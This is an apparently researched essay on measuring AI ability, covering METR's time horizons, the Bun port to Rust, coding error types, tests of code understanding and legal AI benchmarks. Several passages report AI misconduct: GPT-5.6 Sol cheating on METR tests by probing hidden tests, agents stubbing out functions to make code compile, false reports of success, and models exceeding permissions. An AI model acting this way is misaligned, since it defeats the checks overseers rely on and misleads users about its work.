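METR is better known for its time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as a length of task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled programmers to do a range of tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the average time of those who succeed as the length of the task. For some tasks it has to rely on experts' estimates. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. The curve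 has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *p* is the agent's chance of success, and β controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The horizon says nothing about how long the agent works, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists how METR's estimates have grown.

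| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. But a model that fails half the time is of limited use to anyone who can't check its work. At an 80% success rate, its horizon was reportedly only about 3 hours. If both figures are right, the formula gives a β of about 0.83, and the curve predicts 95% success only on tasks that take a person less than half an hour. The half-hour figure is an extrapolation, and METR doesn't publish horizons for very high success rates because measuring them would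 require many more short tasks.

METR itself distrusts its longest estimates. To find where a model starts to fail, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and its test has few that the best models can't do. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. Even below 16 hours, the uncertainty is large. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee quotes David Rein of METR calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

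GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited flaws in the tests instead of solving the tasks. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted those runs. METR doesn't regard any of these values as a reliable measure of the model's ability.

The tasks are also tidier than most paid work because they are self-contained and a program can score them. METR compares them to work for a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't know the project. A programmer who has worked on the same code for years might finish a "two-hour" task much faster.

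In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that this difference is large and growing. He compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and finds that the tasks models complete in practice are much shorter than forecast. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of the chart predicted. "16 hours" should therefore not be taken as two days of an experienced employee's work, though this doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

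METR has since changed its tests. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a test of conceptual reasoning. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities useful for AI research were improving fast but becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes the new tasks as much longer and more open-ended than the old ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on work that requires judgement than on coding. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful.

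### The arithmetic of long tasks

Long tasks are harder partly because they give a model more chances to go wrong. Suppose a task has 20 steps, a model gets each one right 95% of the time, and one mistake ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all 20 right is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%.

| Success rate per step | All of 20 steps | All of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
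| 90% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

Small gains in reliability therefore matter a lot in long tasks. Increasing the success rate per step from 95% to 99% more than doubles the chance of finishing 20 steps and raises the chance of finishing 100 steps about sixtyfold.

Correcting mistakes raises the completion rate just as avoiding them does. If the model that is right 95% of the time also corrects four out of five of its errors, 1% of its steps end up wrong, and it completes the 20 steps 82% of the time. Programming is well suited to this, since an agent can run the code, read the error message and try again. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the time horizon, attributes much of the growth in horizons to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes.

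Real errors are not independent, however. METR found that, among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If errors were only chance slips at each step, we would expect mixed results on nearly all of the tasks. Running the model again helps with the mixed tasks but not with those it always fails, probably because it lacks some knowledge or keeps making the same wrong assumption.

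### Moving Bun to another language

The largest well-documented success of 2026 is the translation of Bun from the programming language Zig to another, Rust. Bun is a toolkit for running and testing JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, which leaves the programmer to decide when to release memory. Releasing memory too early, or twice, had regularly caused crashes. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a program, rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for the translation. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has reason to present the result favourably.

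Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. The work took 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once, and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and turned the results into a written guide. He then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. One agent translated a file, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewing agents saw only the changed code, not the first agent's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the output and, when he saw a problem, adjusted the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

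Within two minutes of the start of the full run, agents were using commands that interfered with one another's work. The translated code didn't run at first, and at one point the compiler listed about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided up and fixed. The new version then had to pass Bun's own tests, more than 60,000 of them on Linux. The tests didn't need to be changed because they were written in TypeScript, not Zig. Two days after the first full run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner accepted the new code once every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, with none deleted or skipped.

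By the time he published his account in July, users and developers had found 19 faults introduced by the translation, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line that checked a condition also updated a record. Zig always runs such a line, but Rust leaves this kind of check out of the finished product, so the update ran only in the version developers use for debugging. In another, an agent had put in a temporary value of 64 where the original allowed up to 2,048, and nobody replaced it, so large projects hit a limit on the number of file names and crashed.

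Two agents had reviewed every line, but neither they nor the tests caught these faults. This fits the point about independence, that a second copy of the same model is likely to overlook some of what the first missed.

Others have confirmed that the new version works in practice. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, found the names of 563 Rust source files from Bun in the released version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Prisma, a database company, reported that the Rust version worked better for its purposes than the previous stable release, but that people still needed to review the translated code and audit the parts where Rust's memory checks do not apply. Bun (2026) made the Rust version standard on 20 August and reported that the first update after that fixed 202 issues. That number doesn't measure the quality of the translation, because the old version also had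 many bugs, 128 of which were already gone in the Rust version.

The project also suited a model unusually well. The old program defined exactly what the new one should do, and a huge set of tests could show where the two differed. Sumner had made the main design decisions years earlier. The port is strong evidence that models can complete very large programming jobs given a precise target and competent supervision, but much weaker evidence that they can decide what to build.

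### Which errors have become rare, and which persist

Good agents now rarely deliver code that won't run, because they can run it themselves and fix what fails. They can also do most short, self-contained tasks of the kind that GPT-4 failed. The remaining errors tend to be ones that neither a compiler nor an ordinary test will reveal.

**Misread requirements.** During the Bun port, Sumner wanted all the parts of the program to compile. Some agents achieved this by replacing functions that contained errors with empty placeholders, which met the literal request but defeated its purpose. A rule telling the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds stopped this within hours. METR's maintainers also rejected some patches for not resolving the issue. The general rate of such errors is hard to estimate because, as OpenAI's audits show, a vague request can easily make a reasonable solution look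 like a misreading.

**Poorly designed patches** may do no harm at first but make every later change harder. A benchmark that scores each patch once doesn't measure this extra work for maintainers. The best figure for how common the problem is comes from METR, which found that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that passed the tests, although that half includes patches with actual bugs.

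**Security flaws.** Tests mostly check that a program handles ordinary input correctly, so they can miss flaws that an attacker could trigger with unexpected input. In one part of the Bun port, the new code freed memory that another component would still use, a mistake that attackers can sometimes exploit. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewing agent caught the mistake. *Bun's Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs (2026)*, a summary of the project's changes in the week of the switch, counts 36 security problems that the team patched. Some may already have been in the Zig version, so this is not an error rate for the model, but it shows how much security work can remain when all the tests pass.

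**False reports of success.** An agent may say it has fixed a bug or run the tests when it hasn't. This is worse than an ordinary failure because it discourages people from checking. Sumner checked for himself that Bun's tests were running and not being skipped. Engadget's *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, released in September 2026, lie less about the results of their coding work. That would be an improvement over earlier models, but it doesn't show how often the problem still occurs.

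METR (2026) counts a model as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test environment, or uses a strategy the task forbids, to get a better score. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard harness. In one task, it hid code in its early submissions to reveal the contents of the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

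Newer models do better by their makers' own measurements. OpenAI tested whether models exceed their permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that customers get, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to get around its boundaries about 85% less often than earlier models, according to Engadget. A model that never misbehaves in one test may still misbehave in a situation its developers didn't anticipate.

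## Whether programming errors show shallow understanding

Critics who think LLMs have only a shallow understanding of code often argue from particular mistakes. A model writes a difficult program correctly and then misses something a first-year student would notice, so the critic concludes that it never understood what it was writing. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The model makes a certain error, E.
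2. Nobody who understood the code would make E.
3. Therefore the model does not understand the code.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one premise. But it applies to only one piece of code, and a model that misunderstands one program may still understand another.

The first premise can be false because something other than the model caused the error. OpenAI's audits, for example, traced many apparent failures to faulty tests. The premise can also be out of date, since a mistake by GPT-4 is weak evidence about Fable 5.2. Finally, "makes E" could mean once or every time. An error that occurs on every attempt is better evidence of missing knowledge than one that occurs only on some.

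### Errors that experts make

The second premise is harder to defend, because programmers who plainly understand their code still make mistakes in it. For example, the software engineer Joshua Bloch announced in 2006 that his binary search code in Java's standard library had contained a bug for about nine years. Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by checking the middle and discarding the half that can't contain it. Bloch's code found the middle by adding the positions of the two ends and halving the sum, but in an extremely long list the sum was too large for the variable that held it.

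Memory mistakes regularly crashed Bun even though Sumner had written it himself, and METR's maintainers would have rejected about a third of the human patches. The second premise is therefore false for many of the errors that critics cite, including forgotten edge cases and mishandled memory.

*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes a bias that makes the premise look stronger than it is. Researchers have been very sceptical of machines' performance but have paid much less attention to the human performance they compare it with. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls the result "anthropofabulation", which means scoring animals or machines against an inflated picture of what people can do. A fair comparison needs the rate at which experts make the same error under the same conditions, which most experiments on LLMs and code don't measure.

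The premise that nobody who understood the code would make such an error is more plausible for stranger errors. For example, a programmer who has just written an accurate comment about a quantity rarely misuses it on the next line. Even then, "nobody" is too strong, and with "hardly anybody" the critic can argue only that shallow understanding is probable.

### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does with that knowledge on a given occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction. Native English speakers who accidentally say "swimmed" still know the past tense of "swim", and people who lose track of a very long sentence usually know the grammar but have run out of working memory.

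Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should interpret machines' failures in the same way. One of his examples is infants, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. Psychologists suspected that poor hand control was the cause, so they showed infants scenes in which objects either rested on a surface or floated in the air. The infants looked longer at the floating objects, which suggests that they expected those objects to fall.

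Removing an obstacle to performance can also confirm a difference in competence. Chimpanzees can't produce the sounds of English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never its grammar. This failure was much better evidence that he lacked the competence than a failure to speak English would have been, because his vocal tract couldn't explain it.

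Firestone recommends three ways to compare people and machines fairly: give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or give each a version of the task that suits it. His detailed cases come from image recognition, but *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the same distinction to LLMs. In programming, a model may break a project's conventions because the relevant file was not in its context, the text it can process at one time. It may also miscalculate because it could not run the code, or do the wrong thing because the request was unclear.

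These explanations could excuse any failure, so researchers have to remove the suspected obstacle and test again, as Nim's teachers did.

### Changing a program without changing what it does

In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) gave 14 models short Python functions from CRUXEval, a public benchmark, and asked what each function would return for a given input. The models could not run the code. Someone who understands a function should also be able to predict its output for other inputs, and after edits to the code that don't change its behaviour.

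The researchers made three kinds of change. They generated ten new inputs for each of 684 functions. They rewrote code without changing its result, for example by turning one kind of loop into another or inserting lines that have no effect. They also replaced the names in each function with common but usually irrelevant names from 50 popular Python projects. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions by the three strongest models. The last column shows the percentage of functions for which a model's predictions were correct on every input.

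| Model | Original | New inputs | Rewritten code | New names | Every input right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 97 | 97 | 88 | 94 | 83 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99 | 80 | 76 | 76 | 56 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99 | 99 | 96 | 98 | 97 |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had indistinguishable scores on the original benchmark, but only Gemini kept nearly all its accuracy when the problems changed. Its 99% accuracy on new inputs is good evidence that it could work out what these functions do, because the researchers created those inputs for the study and no answers had been published.

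GPT-5.2 got every input right for 56% of the functions. If it had an independent 80% chance of being right on each input, that figure would have been only about 10%, so it seems to have followed some functions reliably and others poorly.

Part of the study shows how much results can depend on the instructions. Some inputs make a function crash with an exception, Python's report of an error such as asking for the fifth item in a list of three. The original instructions asked for the output without mentioning crashes, and GPT-5.2 identified the right exception only 15% of the time. Adding an instruction to consider exceptions, along with one example, raised its accuracy to 81% and Gemini's from 49% to 98%. Most of the original failures were therefore failures of performance.

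Spiess and colleagues also tested longer instructions, which told the models to track data types as well as exceptions, on inputs that don't cause a crash. With these instructions, GPT-5.2's accuracy on the original, unaltered problems fell from 99% to 76%. In about 4% of the cases it had previously got right, it now predicted a crash that didn't happen. The researchers couldn't explain the other errors.

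New inputs, rewritten code, new names and reworded instructions all lowered GPT-5.2's score from 99% to between 76% and 80%. This suggests that the 99% was exceptional and depended on the exact form of a public benchmark, perhaps because the model had seen the answers in training. The study doesn't test that explanation.

The lower figure may understate what GPT-5.2 can do. Spiess and colleagues used each company's default settings, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* gives the model's default reasoning effort as "none", so it answers without first generating hidden reasoning. People would also make mistakes if they had to state the output of an unfamiliar function immediately. The lack of reasoning could explain why GPT-5.2 did worse than the smaller and older GPT-5 Nano, although Spiess and colleagues suspect that Nano is a compressed version of a larger model and that compression made it less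 dependent on familiar details. Repeating the experiment with reasoning switched on would help to separate the two explanations.

Renaming also hurt earlier reasoning models. *Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F* (2025) reports a test in which models worked out what types of data a function accepts and returns. When names were changed consistently, OpenAI's o3 kept 64% of its original accuracy and Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept 62%, the two best results. But people rely on names too, because programmers choose them to show what a variable is for. If a running total is named "filename", a human reader will probably slow down or make a mistake. Without human results on the same test, we can't tell how much of the drop is specific to LLMs.

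The same caution applies to tracing, which means following a program's execution step by step. Spiess and colleagues counted how many decisions a program made as it ran, such as whether to repeat a loop. Average accuracy across all 14 models was 59% for programs that made at most one decision and 34% for those that made more than 27. People also lose their place in long calculations. Only Gemini 3 Pro didn't get worse as the number of decisions grew.

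### Languages with unfamiliar rules

A harder test is to keep the problem and change the programming language. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) used five "esoteric" languages, which were designed as puzzles or jokes. Brainfuck has eight commands, which mostly move along a row of memory cells and change their contents. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks count as code. Shakespeare programs are written as plays. Any algorithm that can be written in Python can in principle be written in each of these languages, but GitHub, the main public site for code, has at least 340 times as many projects labelled Python as labelled with any of the five.

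Sharma and Chopra set 80 problems in each language, from adding two numbers to classical algorithms. The five models received the language's documentation, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all six hidden tests. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. In the five esoteric languages, the best result was 11.2%, or nine problems, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, whose commands sit on a two-dimensional grid. No model solved any problem outside the easiest group in any of these five languages. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the average score by only 0.8 percentage points.

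In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 usually wrote valid code, and its most common error was a program that ran but gave the wrong answer. In the other three languages, between 70% and 100% of its attempts broke the language's basic rules and never ran.

These results look like strong evidence that the models know Python without understanding programming in general. Then the same problems gave a very different result under other conditions. In a follow-up, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming*, each agent worked through the 80 problems in one continuous session, with tools and a place to keep files. It covered four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda. Vaughan (2026), in *The Metaprogramming Reflex*, lists the average scores:

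| Agent | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.3% |

GPT-5.4 failed almost completely in the first study and succeeded almost completely in the second, so the first study's results mostly reflected its test conditions. Interpreter feedback alone doesn't explain the change, because one version of the first study also let models see the results of their programs and revise up to five times. Models in the first study lacked a workspace where they could build tools and keep what they had learned. Kimi K2.5 had those advantages in the second study and still solved few problems. Its case is more like Nim's, and extra computing effort also did little for the weaker agents.

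The strong agents acquired a usable knowledge of Brainfuck, though they were still poor at writing it directly. For Brainfuck and Befunge-98, they wrote Python programs that generated the code, and their scores dropped sharply when the researchers forbade this. A critic could object that the agents were avoiding the unfamiliar languages, but a generator works only if it applies the rules of the target language correctly, and the agents had to find and fix their own mistakes about those rules. Human programmers build similar tools to avoid writing such code by hand.

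### Correct definitions and wrong applications

Another kind of experiment tests whether a model makes errors that contradict what it has just explained correctly. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) describe how GPT-4o clearly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in it, and then recognised that its own line didn't rhyme. They call this "potemkin understanding", after the Potemkin villages, facades said to have had nothing behind them.

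Mancoridis and colleagues argue that short exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few, consistent ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A teacher can therefore choose a small set of questions, which the paper calls a keystone, such that nobody with a human misunderstanding would answer all of them correctly. If LLMs interpret the concept in the same ways people do, the keystone works for them too. If LLMs have misunderstandings that no person has, a model can pass without grasping the concept.

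The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it failed 40% of the time to produce an example to order, and just as often to edit one. The reported failure rate for judging whether something was an example was 0.55, on a scale where 1 means random guessing, so the models got about 27% of these yes-or-no questions wrong.

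Mancoridis and colleagues also had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, judge what they had produced. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, scored 0.04, yet it misapplied concepts about as often as the other models.

The weakest assumption is that a person who defines a concept correctly understands it, since many students can recite a definition but not apply it. The researchers also tried requiring several correct classifications as well as the definition, and models that met this standard did only modestly better on later questions. They did not give the tasks to people, but relied on examples of errors that they judged no person who understood the concept would make. None of the concepts came from programming, and all the models date from early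 2025 or before. There doesn't seem to be a published replication with 2026 models.

*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports that models often accepted definitions that the researchers had falsified, including 69 that every model accepted. In one case, the definition of a standby component no longer specified which element had to fail before the standby took over. The reasoning models accepted it, while others noticed the gap. Sometimes a model identified the problem in its reasoning but ignored it in its final answer. But people also skim familiar definitions and fill in what they expect to read, so these mistakes are less peculiar than misapplying a rule.

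*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) comes closer to showing potemkin understanding in code. Its tasks include calculations that look standard but fall outside the range in which the usual method works. The researchers calculated beforehand which wrong number each shortcut would give. In the clearest case, seven of nine combinations of model and settings returned exactly the predicted wrong number. Overall, the models solved only 42% of the problems that depended on noticing the limits of a method. One model correctly described a quantity in its comments as an average over a layer, but then used it in the calculation as a flow through the surface. Letting the models reason reduced the failures but didn't eliminate them.

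### What researchers find inside the models

Looking inside a network can help when its behaviour is ambiguous. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on the network's internal activity. If a probe can predict from that activity what a variable does, the network contains that information in some form. In 2024, Jin and Rinard probed a model trained on programs that steer a robot around a grid, and could recover the robot's state partway through a program's run.

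Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, studied the roles that variables play. A "gatherer", for instance, accumulates a total, a "stepper" moves through a predictable sequence, and a "most-wanted holder" keeps the best value so far. Recognising a role requires following how a variable changes, because adding a number to it could be either counting or accumulating. The researchers labelled variables in 126,926 real files and tested five small models whose networks are public.

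The probes scored a variable with a certain role higher than a similar one without it about 91% of the time. Replacing the variable's name with a neutral one lowered this rate by less than two percentage points. So the models' internal information about roles did not depend much on names, though the surrounding code still contained other clues.

The next test, in which Vasson and colleagues edited programs so that a variable lost its role, was less favourable. The probes scored the original above the edited version 81% to 88% of the time, compared with 75% for a classifier that used only the text of the code. But in a yes-or-no classification, the probes still attributed the lost role to 68% to 71% of the edited variables. Much of what they detected was probably code that typically accompanies a role.

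A probe also can't show that the model uses the information. To test this, the researchers altered the internal activity linked to a role while a model was writing code. This sometimes turned an empty function into a working search, but it often broke a correct program. When they counted only changes that left a program passing its tests, these alterations were not clearly better than random ones. The evidence counts against the view that LLMs process only surface text, since they represent some of what a program does. It is much weaker evidence that small models understand this precisely, and nobody has published the same analysis of a model like Astra.

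### Weighing an error against a success

Few errors are impossible for someone who understands, so an error counts as evidence in the same way as the fluent legal answer did earlier, by how much likelier it is under shallow understanding than under deep understanding. Written out, this is Bayes' rule:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if shallow ÷ chance of the evidence if deep)

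As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose we initially consider shallow and deep understanding equally likely. A model makes an error that appears in 40% of trials under shallow understanding and 10% under deep understanding. It then solves an altered version of a familiar problem, which it would do 20% of the time with shallow understanding and 90% of the time with deep understanding.

| Evidence | Chance if shallow | Chance if deep | Odds, shallow to deep | Probability of shallow |
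|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| The error | 40% | 10% | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| The success | 20% | 90% | 0.89 to 1 | 47% |

The error alone looked like convincing evidence of shallow understanding, but one good success more than offset it. Seeing the success first would lead to the same 47%.

By the same calculation, an error that experts who understand the code make in 30% of trials raises the probability of shallow understanding only from 50% to 57%. Bloch's bug is this kind of error. A missed exception is almost no evidence of shallow understanding if the instructions made any model unlikely to mention one. An error is much stronger evidence if the model still makes it with clear instructions, the relevant files and time to reason, and if experts rarely make it under those conditions. The environmental calculations are especially informative because the researchers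 had predicted the exact wrong answer that a familiar shortcut would produce.

Successes need the same scrutiny. If the altered problem closely resembles something in the training data, a model with shallow understanding might solve it 60% of the time instead of 20%. The final probability of shallow understanding would then rise from 47% to 73%.

Adding up many errors is risky as well. Ten independent errors like the one in the example would make the odds about a million to one in favour of shallow understanding, but ten errors that all come from one misread instruction are closer to a single piece of evidence. Critics who collect long lists of failures and enthusiasts who collect successes can both make the mistake of treating related cases as independent.

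### Understanding in degrees

The calculation assumes that understanding is either shallow or deep, which is too simple. Vasson and colleagues summarise research on human programmers that distinguishes knowing which operations a program performs, and in what order, from knowing what the program is for. A person can have one without much of the other. In the Bun port, the agents that replaced faulty functions with empty placeholders could handle the code well enough to make it compile, but missed why it needed to compile.

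Understanding can also vary in how much it covers. In tests by Spiess and colleagues, GPT-5.2 predicted every output for 56% of the functions, and Gemini 3 Pro did so for 97%. It is more natural to say that Gemini understands more of Python, or understands it more reliably, than to say that one model understands it and the other doesn't. A single model may understand Python well, Brainfuck only with the help of tools, and the limits of a scientific approximation badly.

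Melanie Mitchell says in The Yale Review that inconsistent and unhumanlike mistakes show that whatever internal models LLMs have are "not like ours". This is a more careful conclusion than the original argument draws from errors, and the experiments support it better than they support the claim that LLMs understand nothing. But an understanding unlike ours could still be deep in places, and it is hard to predict where from what we know about people.

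Whether shallow understanding of code counts against generality depends on the definition. Morris and colleagues' levels are based on results, so shallowness matters only if it makes the results worse. Under Chollet's definition, shallowness matters a great deal if it means a system needs enormous experience to learn each new language. Gilestro separates intelligence from understanding, so on his account a sceptic can accept that a system achieves goals flexibly and still deny that it understands. He also attributes intelligence mainly to whole systems with tools and memory, which makes the second esoteric-language study more relevant than the first because it tested the agent and not just the network.

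A person who programs by copying examples from the internet has a shallow understanding of code, but we still consider them generally intelligent because we assume they understand other things more deeply, such as their family or their own trade. That assumption is harder to make for an LLM. Programming has many examples to learn from and automatic ways to check answers, so if a model's understanding is shallow there, it is reasonable to suspect that it is no deeper in fields where practice is scarcer and mistakes take longer to discover.

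## Law: exams, research and legal practice

A model can learn law from an enormous amount of text, but it can't test a legal argument by running it, as it can with code. GPT-4 passed the legal profession's licensing exam in 2023, so we can compare an exam result with how well models do the work the exam is supposed to predict.

### The bar exam

Law graduates in the United States usually have to pass a bar exam before they can practise. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which combines multiple-choice questions, essays and practical drafting exercises. The company put this at about the 90th percentile of candidates, compared with about the 10th percentile for GPT-3.5, which scored 213.

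Eric Martínez challenged the percentile later that year. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) recounts that the comparison used February sittings in Illinois, and that February candidates include many people who failed in July and tend to score lower. Suppose a score beats 95% of people retaking the exam and 65% of first-time candidates. It would be at the 89th percentile if 80% of candidates were retaking the exam, but at the 71st if only 20% were. Another objection was that the published essay results showed only GPT-4's best performances. GPT-4 still did well enough to pass, but "90th percentile" overstated how it compared with typical candidates.

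### What a pass implies

A bar exam, like other tests made for people, is better evidence of a person's abilities than of a model's. A graduate who can write a good essay on contract law can normally also notice that a client's letter omits a date and ask for the missing document. Law firms rely on graduates having such abilities without testing for them, but GPT-4's pass gave firms much less reason to assume that the model had them.

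OpenAI said it had checked whether GPT-4 had seen the exam questions in training, but it kept the training data secret, so nobody outside the company could verify the result. *Caveat Lector* (2024) points out that nobody had replicated the pass, and that passing once is weak evidence of how the model would handle real legal problems. It still calls the result impressive, because part of the exam required writing memos about complicated situations. The pass showed that GPT-4 could do some legal reasoning, but researchers had to test the rest of a lawyer's work directly.

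### Comparisons with lawyers and students

Companies that sell legal research software tried to prevent hallucinations with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the software searches a legal database and has the model write an answer from the passages it finds. Some companies promised "hallucination-free" citations. Magesh and Surani tested this claim at Stanford in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), using methods they had committed to in advance. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4 alone. Those products are now old, but the study showed that giving a model real cases doesn't guarantee accurate descriptions of them.

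Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, has compared legal AI tools with lawyers twice. In the February 2025 comparison, lawyers did better at editing contracts and searching company filings, while AI did better at summarising documents and answering questions about them, according to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*.

The second comparison, Vals AI's *VLAIR*, used 200 questions about US law to compare three legal research products and ChatGPT with lawyers from a US firm who worked without generative AI. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that all four AI products scored within four points of one another and equalled or beat the lawyers. WindPress' *Vals Legal AI Report Establishes Alexi as a Leading Legal AI Platform*, a press release for one of the products, gives Alexi's accuracy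 as 80% and the lawyers' as 71%. According to Scott's *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (2025), the lawyers still did better on questions that needed more nuance.

By late 2025, AI matched or beat practising lawyers at answering many research questions. The results may overstate how well the industry's tools perform, though, because vendors could withdraw. LexisNexis pulled out of most of the first study, and at least one major vendor took part in the second but kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025).

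Randomised trials have tested how much AI helps people do legal work. In the first, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), some law students had GPT-4, and graders marked the work without knowing who had used it. The students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently.

A later trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview and the RAG tool Vincent AI. The 127 students each did two tasks with o1-preview, two with Vincent and two without AI, according to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025). The tasks included writing to a client and drafting a contract. Both tools substantially improved quality in four of the six tasks, according to LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025).

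The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* describes a third trial, published in April 2026, with about 100 students. Those who used AI early on did better later, even without it, which suggests that the AI helped them understand the material as well as write about it. None of the three trials shows what a model can do alone, because students could correct or ignore its suggestions. Experienced lawyers might also benefit less than students.

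### Long assignments

The newest tests give the whole task to an agent. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 413 research questions that 15 practising attorneys wrote and reviewed, spending about four hours on each. Every question has a list of requirements for a correct answer, nine on average. The agent has up to three hours to search the web and a database of court opinions. Its answer counts only if it meets every requirement and its sources are valid. An LLM grades the answers, and in a trial it agreed with the majority of a group of attorneys about as often as attorneys agreed with one another.

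Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, created a test of longer assignments, described in *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026). Each assignment imitates a partner's request to a junior lawyer, with an instruction of about 50 words and a folder of documents, some of them irrelevant. In one assignment, about a fictional $458 million takeover, the agent has to find every contract term that the change of ownership would trigger, assess the risks and write a memo for the board. The agent must again meet every requirement on the grading list, which has 57 requirements covering nine legal issues that the designers planted in the documents.

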